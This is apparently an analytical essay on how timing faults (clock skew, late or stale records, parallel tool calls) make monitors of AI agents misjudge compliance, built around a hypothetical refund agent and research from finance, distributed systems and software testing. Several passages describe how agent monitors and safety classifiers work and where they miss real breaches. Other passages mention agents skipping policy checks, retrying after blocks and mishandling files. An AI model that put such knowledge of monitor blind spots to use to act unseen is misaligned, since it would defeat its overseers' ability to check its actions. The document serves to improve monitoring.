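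Refresh-time sampling is a compromise between the two methods. The analyst waits until every log has at least one new record, takes the latest value from each, and then repeats the process. In the example, the analyst takes values at 12, 26, 45 and 60 seconds, and the sum is 9 + 4 − 2 + 4 = 15. This is better than 6, but the +3 at 24 seconds still falls into different intervals in the two logs.

For two Poisson logs with the same rate, refresh-time sampling keeps two-thirds of the true correlation. The average wait for both logs to update is 1.5 mean gaps. The older of the two values is then half a mean gap old on average, so the logs share one mean gap of time out of 1.5. Sampling at equal intervals of 1.5 mean gaps and filling forward keeps only 48%.

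Refresh-time sampling is limited to the rate of the slowest log. If nine systems report every second and a tenth reports every minute, the analyst discards 59 out of every 60 records from the other nine. The Hayashi-Yoshida method keeps them all, but it works on only two logs at a time. *Pre-averaging estimators of the ex-post covariance matrix in noisy diffusion models* notes that the results for separate pairs may be inconsistent with each other. They could imply that log A moves closely with log B, and B with C, while A and C move in opposite directions.

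### Wrong clocks and noisy values

All three methods rely on the timestamps. Mastromatteo and colleagues calculate how a constant lag of *τ* seconds between two series affects their measured correlation, and the same calculation applies to clock skew. With complete logs and equal intervals of length *Δ*, the measured correlation is 1 − *τ*/*Δ* times the true one, or zero if *Δ* is no longer than *τ*. A skew of 15 seconds therefore removes a quarter of the correlation at one-minute intervals and all of it at 15-second intervals. If each log gets only one record a minute on average, the same skew lowers the measured correlation at one-minute intervals from 37% to 35% of the true one, so an investigator might not notice the skew until someone increases the logging rate.

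The Hayashi-Yoshida estimator has a similar weakness. Chang and colleagues note that it can't account for leads and lags, because it assumes that no correlation extends beyond the overlapping intervals. Skew can make two intervals that overlapped appear separate. For two Poisson logs with record rate *λ* and skew *τ*, the share of the correlation that remains is (1 + *λτ*)e^(−*λτ*), which is 97% for a skew of a quarter of the mean gap between records, 74% for one mean gap and 4% for five. Five seconds of skew therefore has little effect on logs with a record every minute, but removes 96% of the correlation if they have one every second. Refresh-time sampling has the same problem, since frequent records make its intervals short.

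Random timestamp errors should matter less if they are small compared with the gaps between records. In the Hayashi-Yoshida sum, they mostly add or remove pairs that barely overlap. In refresh-time sampling, they can change which record counts as the latest. With equal intervals, they move changes near a boundary into the wrong interval.

Finance researchers have paid more attention to errors in the values, such as those in a balance that sometimes includes pending payments. *Efficient covariance estimation for asynchronous noisy high-frequency data* (2008) shows that, with such errors, the plain Hayashi-Yoshida estimate does not converge to the true covariance, however many records there are. Christensen, Podolskij and Vetter (2013), in *On covariation estimation for multivariate continuous Itô semimartingales with noise*, avoid this problem by averaging neighboring values before pairing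 the changes.

### What carries over to agents

These methods work best on an agent's numerical records, such as account balances, disk use and the number of open tickets, because a later record makes up for a missed one. Even for these records, the size of the effect in agent logs has been calculated, not measured.

Much of an agent's log consists of separate events, such as tool calls, which have no value between records. An analyst can count events per interval instead, but an action and its effect can still look unrelated. Take the earlier refund example, in which the agent pays ten seconds after each approval and the analyst dates approvals by the first once-a-minute copy that shows them. If approvals come at random, the correlation between approvals and payments per minute is only 1/6, although every approval led to a payment. Approvals appear 30 seconds late on average, but the two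 counts for each minute cover approvals from periods that start 50 seconds apart, so the periods overlap by only 10 seconds out of 60. With ten-minute counts, the same offset matters less and the correlation is 0.92.

A high correlation between counts doesn't show which payment belongs to which approval. *Correlation emergence in two coupled simulated limit order books* (2024) describes a similar difficulty in simulated markets, where a trader links two sets of orders and some events have no unique alignment in time. Measuring time in tool calls instead of seconds probably wouldn't help either. *The Epps effect under alternative sampling schemes* (2020) finds that this effect persists in South African stocks when time is measured in trades or trading volume.

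Agents also break the assumption that one change doesn't predict the next, because they retry failed calls, repeat steps in loops and wait for results. Tóth and Kertész give a more general formula, which calculates the covariance over a long interval as a weighted sum of the covariances at every lag between shorter ones. A minute contains six ten-second intervals, so same-interval covariance gets a weight of 6, covariance at a lag of one interval gets 5 in each direction, and so on down to 1. If an effect always follows its action by exactly ten seconds, and the actions are unrelated to one another, the correlation is zero over ten seconds and 5/6 over a minute, even with perfect logs.

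That fall in correlation is genuine, so correcting it would be a mistake. Chang and colleagues make this point about markets. In a Hawkes process, a model where events trigger later events, correlation still falls at short intervals after a correction for record times. But noisy prices can leave a similar pattern, so we can't tell the cause from the remaining fall alone.

The most serious difference is that an agent's actions can determine what gets recorded. Hayashi and Yoshida assume that record times are independent of the values, and they concede that this may be too restrictive even for markets. In *Estimation of Integrated Quadratic Covariation With Endogenous Sampling Times* (2015), Potiron and Mykland study the case where this assumption fails. In their simplest model, a new record appears whenever the price has moved by a set amount. The Hayashi-Yoshida estimate is then biased, and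 they show how to estimate the bias and subtract it. A monitoring system that reports a balance only after it has changed by $100 would time its records in the same way.

Correcting for mismatched timing does not recover records that are lost because the agent is busy. Suppose payments come at random and the logging system loses half of them, also at random. The correlation between recorded payments per minute and withdrawals from the account falls from 1 to 0.71, but stays positive. Now suppose the agent makes one payment a minute for 90 minutes and 20 a minute for another ten, and the logging system records every payment in the quiet minutes but fails under the heavier load and records none in the busy ones. The recorded correlation is then −1, although the true correlation is 1. No choice of interval or pairing rule can fix this, because the missing payments never appear in a later record.

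## Can a monitor tell which event came first?

Whether a refund broke the rule can depend on whether the approval came before the payment. Patterns across thousands of refunds can't show the order in any one of them, so the monitor has to compare the two records directly, usually by their timestamps.

Suppose a supervisor approves a ticket at 12:00:10.000 and the agent pays 50 milliseconds (ms) later. The ticket system's clock is right, but the payment service's clock runs 200 ms behind it, so the service logs the payment at 12:00:09.850. The payment then appears in the records 150 ms before its approval, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

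The recorded gap is the true gap plus the clock skew. If the only known limit on the skew is that the two clocks are never more than *ε* apart, the true gap could be up to *ε* smaller or larger than the recorded gap. With *ε* at 200 ms, the payment could have come anywhere from 350 ms before the approval to 50 ms after it. A monitor can determine the order from the timestamps only when the recorded gap is larger than *ε*. Because skew can also shrink the recorded gap by up to *ε*, this is guaranteed only when the actual time between the events is more than 2*ε*, here 400 ms.

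If every clock skew from −200 to +200 ms is equally likely, a payment made 50 ms after its approval appears to come first 37.5% of the time. A monitor can prove the true order from the timestamps only 12.5% of the time. Recording the timestamps in microseconds doesn't help, because the clocks can still be off by 200 ms.

A skew of 200 ms is large but possible. Most computers set their clocks over a network with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues report in *Logical Physical Clocks* that NTP error is usually tens of milliseconds over the public internet and one millisecond on a local network in ideal conditions, with occasional errors of 100 ms or more. Two machines that are each 100 ms off in opposite directions are 200 ms apart. In one of their tests on Amazon's cloud, eight machines were on average 9 ms from NTP time, yet one machine received a clock reading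 107.9 ms ahead of its own. The tests date from around 2014 and many data centers now keep better time, but a value of *ε* based on the average error could still be too small.

### Order without clocks

Some pairs of events have an order that no clock error can disturb. A payment service can't receive a request before the harness sends it, whatever the timestamps show. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, built a definition of order on facts like this. Event *a* happened before event *b*, written *a* → *b*, if

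- both are steps of the same process (a program that takes one step at a time) and *a* came first,
- *a* is the sending of a message and *b* is its receipt, or
- a chain of such links leads from *a* to *b*.

If no chain connects the two events in either direction, Lamport calls them concurrent, even if they happened at different times. The term means that neither could have influenced the other through the system's own steps and messages, so those steps and messages don't establish which came first.

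In the next example, the harness sends two tool calls in parallel. One closes the ticket, which ends the approval, and the other pays the refund. The ticket system's clock is 100 ms fast and the payment service's is 100 ms slow. Times in the table are in milliseconds after 12:00:10, and H, T and P stand for the harness, the ticket system and the payment service.

| Event | True time | Local clock | Lamport clock | Vector clock (H, T, P) | Hybrid clock |
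|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: sends "close ticket" | 200 | 200 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (200, 0) |
| H2: sends "pay" | 201 | 201 | 2 | (2, 0, 0) | (201, 0) |
| T1: receives its call | 220 | 320 | 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (320, 0) |
| P1: receives its call | 221 | 121 | 3 | (2, 0, 1) | (201, 1) |
| T2: closes ticket and replies | 230 | 330 | 3 | (1, 2, 0) | (330, 0) |
| H3: receives ticket reply | 240 | 240 | 4 | (3, 2, 0) | (330, 1) |
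| P2: pays and replies | 280 | 180 | 4 | (2, 0, 2) | (201, 2) |
| H4: receives payment reply | 290 | 290 | 5 | (4, 2, 2) | (330, 2) |

The payment was a violation because it came 50 ms after the ticket closed. But the local clocks recorded the payment 150 ms before the closing, so a monitor that relies on them misses the violation.

Happened-before order settles 20 of the 28 possible pairs of events and leaves eight unordered. Four of the eight pair a ticket system event with a payment service event, including the pair that decides the case, T2 and P2. Two more pair the sending of "pay" with each of the ticket system's two events, and the last two pair the arrival of the ticket reply with each of the payment service's two events. An OpenTelemetry trace would have the same gap, because the two tool calls would be sibling spans under one agent run, with only their timestamps to order them.

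Lamport clocks are counters. Each process adds one at every event, attaches its count to every message it sends, and, when it receives a message, moves its own count past the attached one. If *a* → *b*, then *a* always has the lower number. Lamport notes that the reverse can't hold in general, so a lower number doesn't prove that an event came first.

Vector clocks, introduced in 1988, can show both whether one event happened before another and whether the two are concurrent. Each process keeps a count for every process, including itself, showing the latest event there that it could know about. Event *a* happened before *b* exactly when none of *a*'s counts is higher than the matching count for *b* and at least one is lower. The payment has (2, 0, 2), where the zero means that no information from the ticket system had reached the payment service. The closing has (1, 2, 0). Each event has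 at least one count higher than the other's, so the two are concurrent. The drawback is that every timestamp needs an entry for every process, which Kulkarni and colleagues consider prohibitive in large systems.

With hybrid logical clocks, each machine instead keeps the highest clock reading it has seen, either its own or one attached to a message, and a counter for events that share that reading. The payment service's clock read 121 when it received the harness's call, 80 ms earlier than the 201 on the harness's clock when it sent the call. The hybrid timestamp corrects this impossible order by adopting the harness's 201 and raising the counter to 1. The reading and counter fit into an ordinary 64-bit timestamp that stays within the skew limit of the machine's own clock, so people can still read it as a time of day.

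Like Lamport's counters, though, hybrid clocks give an event a lower timestamp if it provably came first, but a lower timestamp doesn't prove that it did. In the table, the Lamport numbers put the closing first (3 against 4), while the hybrid timestamps put the payment first (201 against 330). The order of these two events can't be proved, so both results are arbitrary. A monitor that sorts records by either scheme will produce a sequence that doesn't show which parts of the order are backed by evidence.

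Combining messages with clocks can at least narrow the range of possible gaps between the two events. By the harness's clock alone, the ticket closed between 200 and 240 ms and the payment happened between 201 and 290 ms, so the payment came somewhere from 39 ms before the closing to 90 ms after it. The local timestamps allow anything from 350 ms before to 50 ms after. Together they leave a range from 39 ms before to 50 ms after, which is narrower than either but still doesn't show which event came first.

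Messages sent outside the system can also hide the order of events. In Lamport's example, a person makes a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a second request on another computer. The computers have no record of the call, so they may put the second request first. Similarly, a supervisor might approve a refund and then tell a colleague across the room to start the agent. The approval led to the payment, but no chain of recorded messages connects them.

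Lamport offers two remedies. People can attach the first request's timestamp to the second, or the system can keep the skew between its clocks smaller than the shortest time in which one event could lead to the other (ignoring a tiny correction for clocks that run fast or slow). If no payment can follow its approval in under 50 ms, clocks within 50 ms of each other will never reverse the two. Lamport gives one part in a million as a typical limit on the rate error of a crystal clock. Two clocks with that error in opposite directions would drift 50 ms apart in about seven hours, so they need regular correction.

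### Breaches that possibly or definitely happened

A monitor can still draw useful conclusions when it can't prove the order of some events. Cooper and Marzullo (1991), in *Consistent Detection of Global Predicates*, consider every order of events that fits the observed messages. A condition possibly held if it was true at some point in at least one of those orders, and definitely held if it was true at some point in all of them.

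For the parallel calls, the monitor checks for a forbidden state in which the ticket is closed but the refund is unpaid. The system starts with the ticket open and the refund unpaid, and ends with the ticket closed and the refund paid. Closing first passes through the forbidden state, and paying first avoids it. Both orders fit the messages, so the breach possibly happened, but not definitely. If the harness had waited for the ticket reply before sending "pay", only closing first would fit, and the breach would be definite.

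A monitor can sometimes be certain that an agent broke a rule without knowing which action broke it. Suppose one approval covers one refund and the agent makes two payments in parallel. There is a breach in either order, because the second payment isn't approved, but the monitor can't tell which payment came second.

How much a possible breach matters depends on the monitor's job. Cooper and Marzullo, writing for people who debug programs, argue that if an error state possibly occurred, the program almost certainly has a bug, even if the error didn't occur this time. That argument applies to the refund agent's design, because the harness's own log proves that the harness sent "close ticket" and then "pay" without waiting for a reply, which leaves compliance to chance. The argument doesn't show that this particular payment was improper.

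The method also takes a lot of computation. With *n* processes and up to *k* events in each, the number of combined states can grow as *k*ⁿ. Three processes with 100 events each could have a million combined states, and ten could have 10²⁰. Cooper and Marzullo reduce the number by having processes report only events that might affect the condition. They also describe an alternative that needs less computation. It tests whether a condition holds now by making a process wait before any step that could make the condition false. The waiting can change how the program behaves, and a company may not want a monitor to delay its payments.

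### When the skew has a known limit

A limit on clock skew rules out many of these orders. If two recorded times differ by more than *ε*, the monitor can tell which event came first, so it has to consider both orders only for closer pairs. Stoller's *Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* defines versions of "possibly" and "definitely" based on real-time clocks, and finds that under reasonable assumptions they take less computation to check than Cooper and Marzullo's.

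Later research on runtime verification, which checks a running system against a formal rule, often makes the same assumption and calls it partial synchrony. *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers* (2017) assumes that a protocol such as NTP keeps any two clocks within *ε*, and turns the monitoring problem into logical constraints for a solver, a program that searches for a way to satisfy them all. For the refund agent, the solver would look for an order of events that fits the messages, the timestamps and the limit on skew but breaks the rule. If no such order exists, the agent complied. The paper also argues that any monitor has to give up some accuracy, some efficiency or some of the system's parallelism.

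A monitor also needs a limit on clock skew to check rules with deadlines, because the order of messages doesn't show how much time passed between them. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (2022) checks timed rules that span several blockchains, each with its own clock. For example, an approval might expire after ten minutes, and the logged times might put the payment 100 ms before that deadline. If the clocks could be up to 200 ms apart, a monitor couldn't tell whether the payment was in time.

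The limit helps less when the logs are busier. With *ε* at 200 ms and one record a second on the payment service, an average of 0.4 payment records fall too close to a ticket event to be ordered against it. At 100 records a second, the average is 40. If ten events on each of the two machines fall within the same 200 ms and no messages connect the machines, there are 184,756 possible orders. *Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (2024) avoids listing every order by representing the uncertain stretches as sets of possible values, which is faster but loses some accuracy.

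*Stream-based Decentralized Runtime Verification* (2023) calls a constant limit on skew realistic for large industrial systems. It is more realistic than one perfect shared clock, but the guarantee holds only if the actual skew stays within the limit. An operator who saw the 9 ms average in Kulkarni and colleagues' test and set *ε* to 20 ms would have treated some reversed orders as proven. *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (2020) addresses cases where the skew isn't known precisely, and makes no assumptions about message delays. A monitor can also return "unknown" for pairs of events it can't order.

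### Measured errors in joined records

Stock-market researchers had this problem when trying to work out who had started each trade. Exchange records often omitted that information, so researchers compared the trade's price with the quotes at the time. A buyer had probably started a trade made at the dealer's selling price, and a seller had probably started one made at the dealer's buying price.

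Suppose a dealer offers to buy at $20.00 and sell at $20.10. A customer buys at $20.10, and the dealer responds by raising its prices to $20.10 and $20.20. If the new quote enters the record before the trade, the trade appears to have happened at the dealer's buying price, and a researcher counts the customer's purchase as a sale.

Lee and Ready (1991), in *Inferring Trade Direction from Intraday Data*, found that this did happen and proposed the five-second shift that Hausman, Lo and MacKinlay also used. Many researchers adopted the shift, but it became less accurate as trade reporting got faster. Bessembinder (2003), in *Issues in Assessing Trade Execution Costs*, found that using no lag worked best for deciding who started a trade. Henker and Wang (2006), in *On the Importance of Timing Specifications in Market Microstructure Research*, favored a lag of one second. Once reports arrive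 promptly, a five-second shift creates the error it was meant to remove, because it matches the trade with a stale quote. An operator who corrects an agent's logs by a fixed offset faces the same risk after any upgrade that changes the delay.

The closest measurement for AI agents concerns links between sessions. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, studied 45 sessions of a coding agent on one developer's computer. They tested a rule that infers a hand-off when one session starts within ten minutes of another ending. The rule flagged seven pairs of sessions, six of which shared files, but it missed 18 of the 24 pairs that shared files. The median time between one session writing a file and another reading it was 8.8 days. The comparison is imperfect because it matched files by location rather than content, and a file can change between the two sessions.

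Clock skew probably contributed little to those misses, since all the records came from one machine. Khan and Kumar K S expect ordering problems when a monitor combines an agent's log with file-system events and automated test results. Their check for finished work requires a successful test after the last edit, so a test server with a slow clock could make verified work look unverified. They write that current tools lack causal order across sources and propose hybrid logical clocks, but their prototype still uses ordinary clock time and each record's position in its log.

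Skew can also mislead an analyst trying to work out which stream of events triggers another. Trouleau, Etesami and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Learning Hawkes Processes Under Synchronization Noise*, using Hawkes processes, models in which one event makes later ones more likely. They shifted every timestamp in a stream by the same unknown amount, as a wrong clock would, and applied the standard maximum-likelihood method, which picks the links between streams that make the recorded times most probable.

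In their smallest example, stream A triggers stream B and B has no effect on A. If the shift makes A look earlier relative to B than it was, the method still finds the right direction. If A looks later, some effects seem to precede their causes, and the method infers that each stream triggers the other. When the shift is very large, the connection disappears from the results. A slow clock on the payment service could therefore make payments appear to prompt approvals.

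They then simulated networks of ten streams in which the triggering effect faded with a time constant of one unit. When the random shifts had a standard deviation of one unit, the standard method was wrong about more than 25% of the possible links. Somewhat larger shifts made it worse than guessing. A method that estimates each stream's shift along with the links was nearly 100% accurate with one-unit shifts, but it also failed once the shifts became much larger. The danger therefore depends on how large the shifts are compared with the delay between events. A skew of 200 ms matters far more if an agent acts on an approval in 100 ms than if it takes a minute.

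These error rates come from simulations. On recordings from ten neurons in a monkey's brain, Trouleau and colleagues estimated an average shift of only 12.5 ms, and the two methods agreed on 91% of the links. The true links are unknown, so we can't tell which method is right about the other 9%. A follow-up, *Cumulants of Hawkes Processes are Robust to Observation Noise* (2021), uses summary statistics of the event streams, which random timestamp shifts affect less.

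### What the law requires of clocks

Financial regulators set numerical limits on clock error so that they can reconstruct events across firms. In the EU, a 2017 technical standard under the securities law MiFID II, RTS 25, limited how far a firm's clock could be from Coordinated Universal Time. Delegated Regulation 2025/1155 now covers clock synchronization under the revised rules. In the United States, the plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of stock and options orders, limits how far clocks can be from the official time of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

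Each limit applies to one clock, so two compliant clocks can differ by up to twice the limit. By the earlier argument, two events must then be more than four times the limit apart to guarantee that their timestamps show which came first.

| Rule | Activity | Largest clock error | Gap certain to prove order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTS 25 | High-frequency trading | 0.1 ms | Over 0.4 ms |
| RTS 25 | Most other electronic trading | 1 ms | Over 4 ms |
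| RTS 25 | Trading by voice | 1 second | Over 4 seconds |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Exchanges' electronic systems | 0.1 ms | Over 0.4 ms |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Brokers' electronic systems | 50 ms | Over 200 ms |
| Consolidated Audit Trail | Manual orders | 1 second | Over 4 seconds |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk AI systems | No limit | None |

If clocks met the EU's accuracy limits for electronic trading, a monitor could easily tell which came first when an approval and a payment were 50 ms apart. The American limit for brokers is too loose to guarantee this.

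Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system's operation and follow up problems after it goes on sale, with a level of traceability suited to the system's purpose. The article sets no requirement for clock accuracy, timestamp resolution or synchronization between machines, though suitable traceability arguably implies suitable clocks. Its only specific rule about time is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must contain the start and end date and time of each use. A log could comply with the article and still show a payment before its approval when the approval came first.

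The refund agent probably falls outside Article 12, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and credit scoring but not paying refunds. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 12 would apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

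## When does a timing fault look like misbehavior?

An agent can follow every rule and still leave records that suggest it broke one. The table lists six ways this can happen to the refund agent.

| What happened | What the monitor has | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at 12:00:10, payment at 12:00:20 | The payment record at 12:00:21, the approval record only at 12:00:25 | The agent skipped the approval |
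| The agent reads "approved" in the live ticket and pays at 12:00:20 | A copy from 12:00:00 that reads "not approved" | The agent ignored the ticket's status |
| The harness gets no reply and resends a $40 payment, and the payment service ignores the second request | Two $40 payment calls | The agent paid twice |
| Twenty payments over ten minutes | Twenty records that arrive in the same second | The agent made a burst of payments |
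| The agent tries to edit a ticket and the ticket system refuses | A record that the edit started, and none of how it ended | The agent changed the ticket |
| A supervisor tells the agent to pay, and it pays | The payment's span, without the parent span that holds the instruction | The agent acted without instruction |

A monitor that waited five seconds after each payment record would avoid the first error. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor reviews sessions only after they end, so a record that is a few seconds late should do no harm. A monitor meant to stop a bad payment before it goes through can't wait until the session ends. It also can't treat every missing approval as merely late, because an agent can skip a step. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark with refund tasks and deliberately altered one decision in each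 faulty run, such as by making the agent skip the policy check. If an agent made the check but the record of it arrived late, the log would at first look the same.

When the monitor has a stale copy of the ticket, the agent looks worse because it seems to have acted against information it had, though the two actually read different versions. Sometimes the agent has the old version, a fault Wang and colleagues also introduced on purpose. A mismatch between the payment and the monitor's copy doesn't show whether the agent or the monitor had the old version.

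Repeated calls are hard to judge because agents really do repeat themselves. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, a research agent called a web search tool with the wrong arguments, got an error, and kept sending the same call. In another, a team of six coding agents retried many times because they were competing for locked files. The two payment calls in the table are also accurate records, since the harness did send two requests, but a monitor applying a rule about payments should count payments rather than requests.

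The burst matters if the company has a rule such as "no more than five refunds a minute". The agent made two a minute, but a network fault delayed the records, so a monitor that counts them by arrival time finds twenty in one second. Counting by event time gives the correct rate. Elastic's recorder saves its records on the laptop for another program to send, so it could produce a burst like this whenever a developer reconnects after working offline.

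Log records made at the start of a tool call mislead a monitor that treats every call as a completed action. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a second model, the classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when the classifier blocks an action, the refusal goes back to the agent as the result of the tool call. Until the monitor receives that result, it would count a blocked deletion as a deletion. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one blocked call.

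Anthropic tried a version of the same classifier that received the agent's tool calls but not the user's messages, which gives some idea of what happens when the instruction is missing. This version let through fewer dangerous actions than the others, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic removed the messages on purpose, so the test doesn't show how often instructions go missing in practice. In a standard trace, the instruction can be missing temporarily even when no record is lost, because the span for the whole run arrives last.

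### How often a stale copy causes a false alarm

The earlier formula for refunds that seem to come before their approvals also gives the false-alarm rate in case A, because the monitor flags a proper payment unless a copy falls between the approval and the payment. If approvals fall at random, copies arrive instantly every *T* seconds, and the agent always pays *g* seconds after the approval, with *g* less than *T*, then

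probability of a false alarm = 1 − *g*/*T*

With *g* = 10 and *T* = 60, the monitor flags 83% of proper payments. Copying the tickets every 20 seconds reduces this to 50%, and copying them at least every 10 seconds reduces it to zero.

Slow delivery makes the monitor more likely to flag a payment. If each copy takes *L* seconds to arrive, the probability becomes 1 − (*g* − *L*)/*T* for any *g* between *L* and *T* + *L*. A five-second delivery time raises it from 83% to 92%. If *g* is less than *L*, the agent pays before the copy can arrive, so the monitor flags every payment.

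Under this formula, faster payments produce more false alerts. A clerk who takes two minutes to pay each approved refund would never trigger one. If the company replaces the clerk with an agent that pays in ten seconds and keeps the same monitor, five in six refunds trigger alerts, even though the agent follows the rule as well as the clerk did.

The error rate depends on how payment times vary, not only on their average. An agent that always takes exactly 60 seconds causes no false alarms with one-minute copies. If its times instead follow an exponential distribution with a 60-second average, in which many are short and a few are very long, the monitor flags 37% of proper payments.

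### Tests that fail correct programs

Software developers have a similar problem with automated tests, which run a program and check the result. Developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the program. Researchers have studied the causes in detail, and a common one is that the test checks the result too early.

The first extensive study of the causes was *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), by Luo, Hariri and colleagues. They searched the change history of the Apache Software Foundation's open-source projects for the fragments "intermit" and "flak" and found 1,129 changes, of which 486 seemed to fix distinct flaky tests. They examined 201 of those, from 51 projects, and identified the cause in 161. In 74 of these (46%), the test had started an operation and used the result without properly waiting for it, a category they called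 "async wait".

One of their examples comes from HBase, a database. The test started a server, paused for two seconds, and then checked that the server was online. If the server took longer than two seconds to respond, the test failed, even though the server was working. Much as in case A, the program was correct, but the check relied on a state that was about to change. The developers fixed the test by making it wait for the server to respond, for up to 180 seconds.

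Most later studies found a smaller share. Async wait accounted for 22% of the flaky tests that Mozilla's developers classified in *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), 19.6% of the fixes in *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in JavaScript* (2022), and 33.9% of the 53 tests in *A Preliminary Study of Fixed Flaky Tests in Rust Projects on GitHub* (2025). Lam, Muşlu and colleagues (2020) found async wait to be the most common category in Microsoft's own projects. *FlakyGuard* (2025), which covers 1,115 industrial tests, groups async wait with other faults that depend on the order in which parts of a program happen to run. That group was the largest, and async wait made up 42% of it.

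The lowest figure for async wait, 9%, is also among the most recent. It comes from *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System* (Berndt, Bach and Baltes, 2026), which used language models to classify 559 fixed problems in the tests of SAP HANA, a commercial database. Another 23% of the problems were concurrency faults, in which parallel operations interfere with each other, and 16% were timeouts, so timing-related causes made up almost half of the total.

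A monitor that waits only the average delivery time for an approval record would treat a slightly late record as missing. SAP had a similar problem with its system tests. Developers had given each test its own time limit, close to its average running time, so a slightly slow run could fail. Timeouts caused 18% of the problems in system tests, compared with 7% in the smaller unit tests, which shared a one-hour limit that they rarely came near. After SAP harmonized the limits in early 2024, the two shares became similar.

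These percentages describe fixes, and developers may not fix the most frequent faults first. *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) makes this criticism and notes that the one study that found flaky tests by running them repeatedly identified network problems and randomness as the main causes instead. It is therefore safer to conclude that timing is a common cause of false failures than to apply any one percentage to agents.

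A false failure can also point to a real defect. Luo and colleagues found that 24% of the fixes changed the program, not just the test, and that 94% of those changes corrected a real bug. The refund agent discussed earlier has this kind of defect, because it sends "close ticket" and "pay" in parallel.

Developers can rerun a failing test to check whether the failure is repeatable. At the time of Luo and colleagues' study, Google reran a failing test ten times and labeled it flaky if it passed even once. A monitor can't rerun a deployed agent's action, such as a refund, to see whether the events occur in a different order.

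### When real breaches are rare

Google's tests failed 1.6 million times on an average day, and flaky tests caused only 73,000 of those failures, or 4.6%. Most failures were real because developers often break code. If an agent rarely breaks its rules, a similar rate of false alarms would make up a much larger share of the alerts.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and one is a real breach. The monitor detects 90% of breaches, and timing faults make it flag 1% of proper actions. It then raises about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,999) and an expected 0.9 true ones, so only about one alert in 112 is real. Better detection hardly helps, because even if the monitor caught every breach, only about one alert in 101 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, timing faults would have to trigger false alarms on only about one in 11,000 proper actions.

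The 1% rate is an assumption, and a bad copying schedule can make the rate much higher. At the 83% rate from case A, 10,000 refunds would produce more than 8,300 false alarms.

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits this argument to Axelsson, who applied it to the detection of computer break-ins. The argument explains much of what happens in security operations centers, the teams that review a company's security alerts. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyzed 115 million alerts from one such center at an American supercomputing facility and found that about 0.01% related to successful attacks. The center had nine staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, some of which software handled automatically.

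Timing probably wasn't the main reason for the rest. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of the alerts as benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation, and at least 27% as failed attacks. The security staff interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most false alarms to benign triggers. A monitor of AI agents is likely to have this problem in addition to timing errors.

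Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. A fast first check wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second check cut this to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%. If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, those rates would give about 40 false alarms and 0.83 true ones per 10,000 actions, so about one alert in 49 would be real. Most of these alerts never reach a person, because the agent gets the refusal and tries another way. The classifier's mistakes are errors of judgment, and the test doesn't show how many involved timing.

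Small tests can't establish that a monitor's error rate is low enough. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the detector caught all 72 faulty runs and interrupted none of the 24 clean ones. But a detector that wrongly interrupts 1% of clean runs would still have a 79% chance of interrupting none of 24.

Averages also hide that timing errors come in clusters. If the copying job stops for an hour, the monitor flags every refund that a supervisor approves and the agent pays during that hour. A reviewer who recognizes the outage may then dismiss all the alerts together, including any that are real.

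### What false alarms do to reviewers

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people who see many false alarms to miss the real ones. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how quickly it sets in. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 51 volunteers each judged 50 simulated alarms about suspicious logins. Half the alarms were false for one group and 86% for the other. The median volunteer in each group recognized about 85% of the real attacks, with no significant difference between the groups. But the group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and only a third of the alarms they escalated were real, compared with 80% in the other group.

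That is fairly encouraging, but the sessions lasted less than an hour, and the rate of false alarms was only 86%, compared with 99% in the refund example. The paper cites earlier work by Sawyer and Hancock that did find a drop in detection at 99%.

Anthropic got a much worse result with coding agents. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Once per session, it replaced the command in an ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, and 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing such prompts with its classifier.

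The drop during a session is still hard to dismiss, and it fits other evidence. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, so they seem to pay attention when asked about something larger. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

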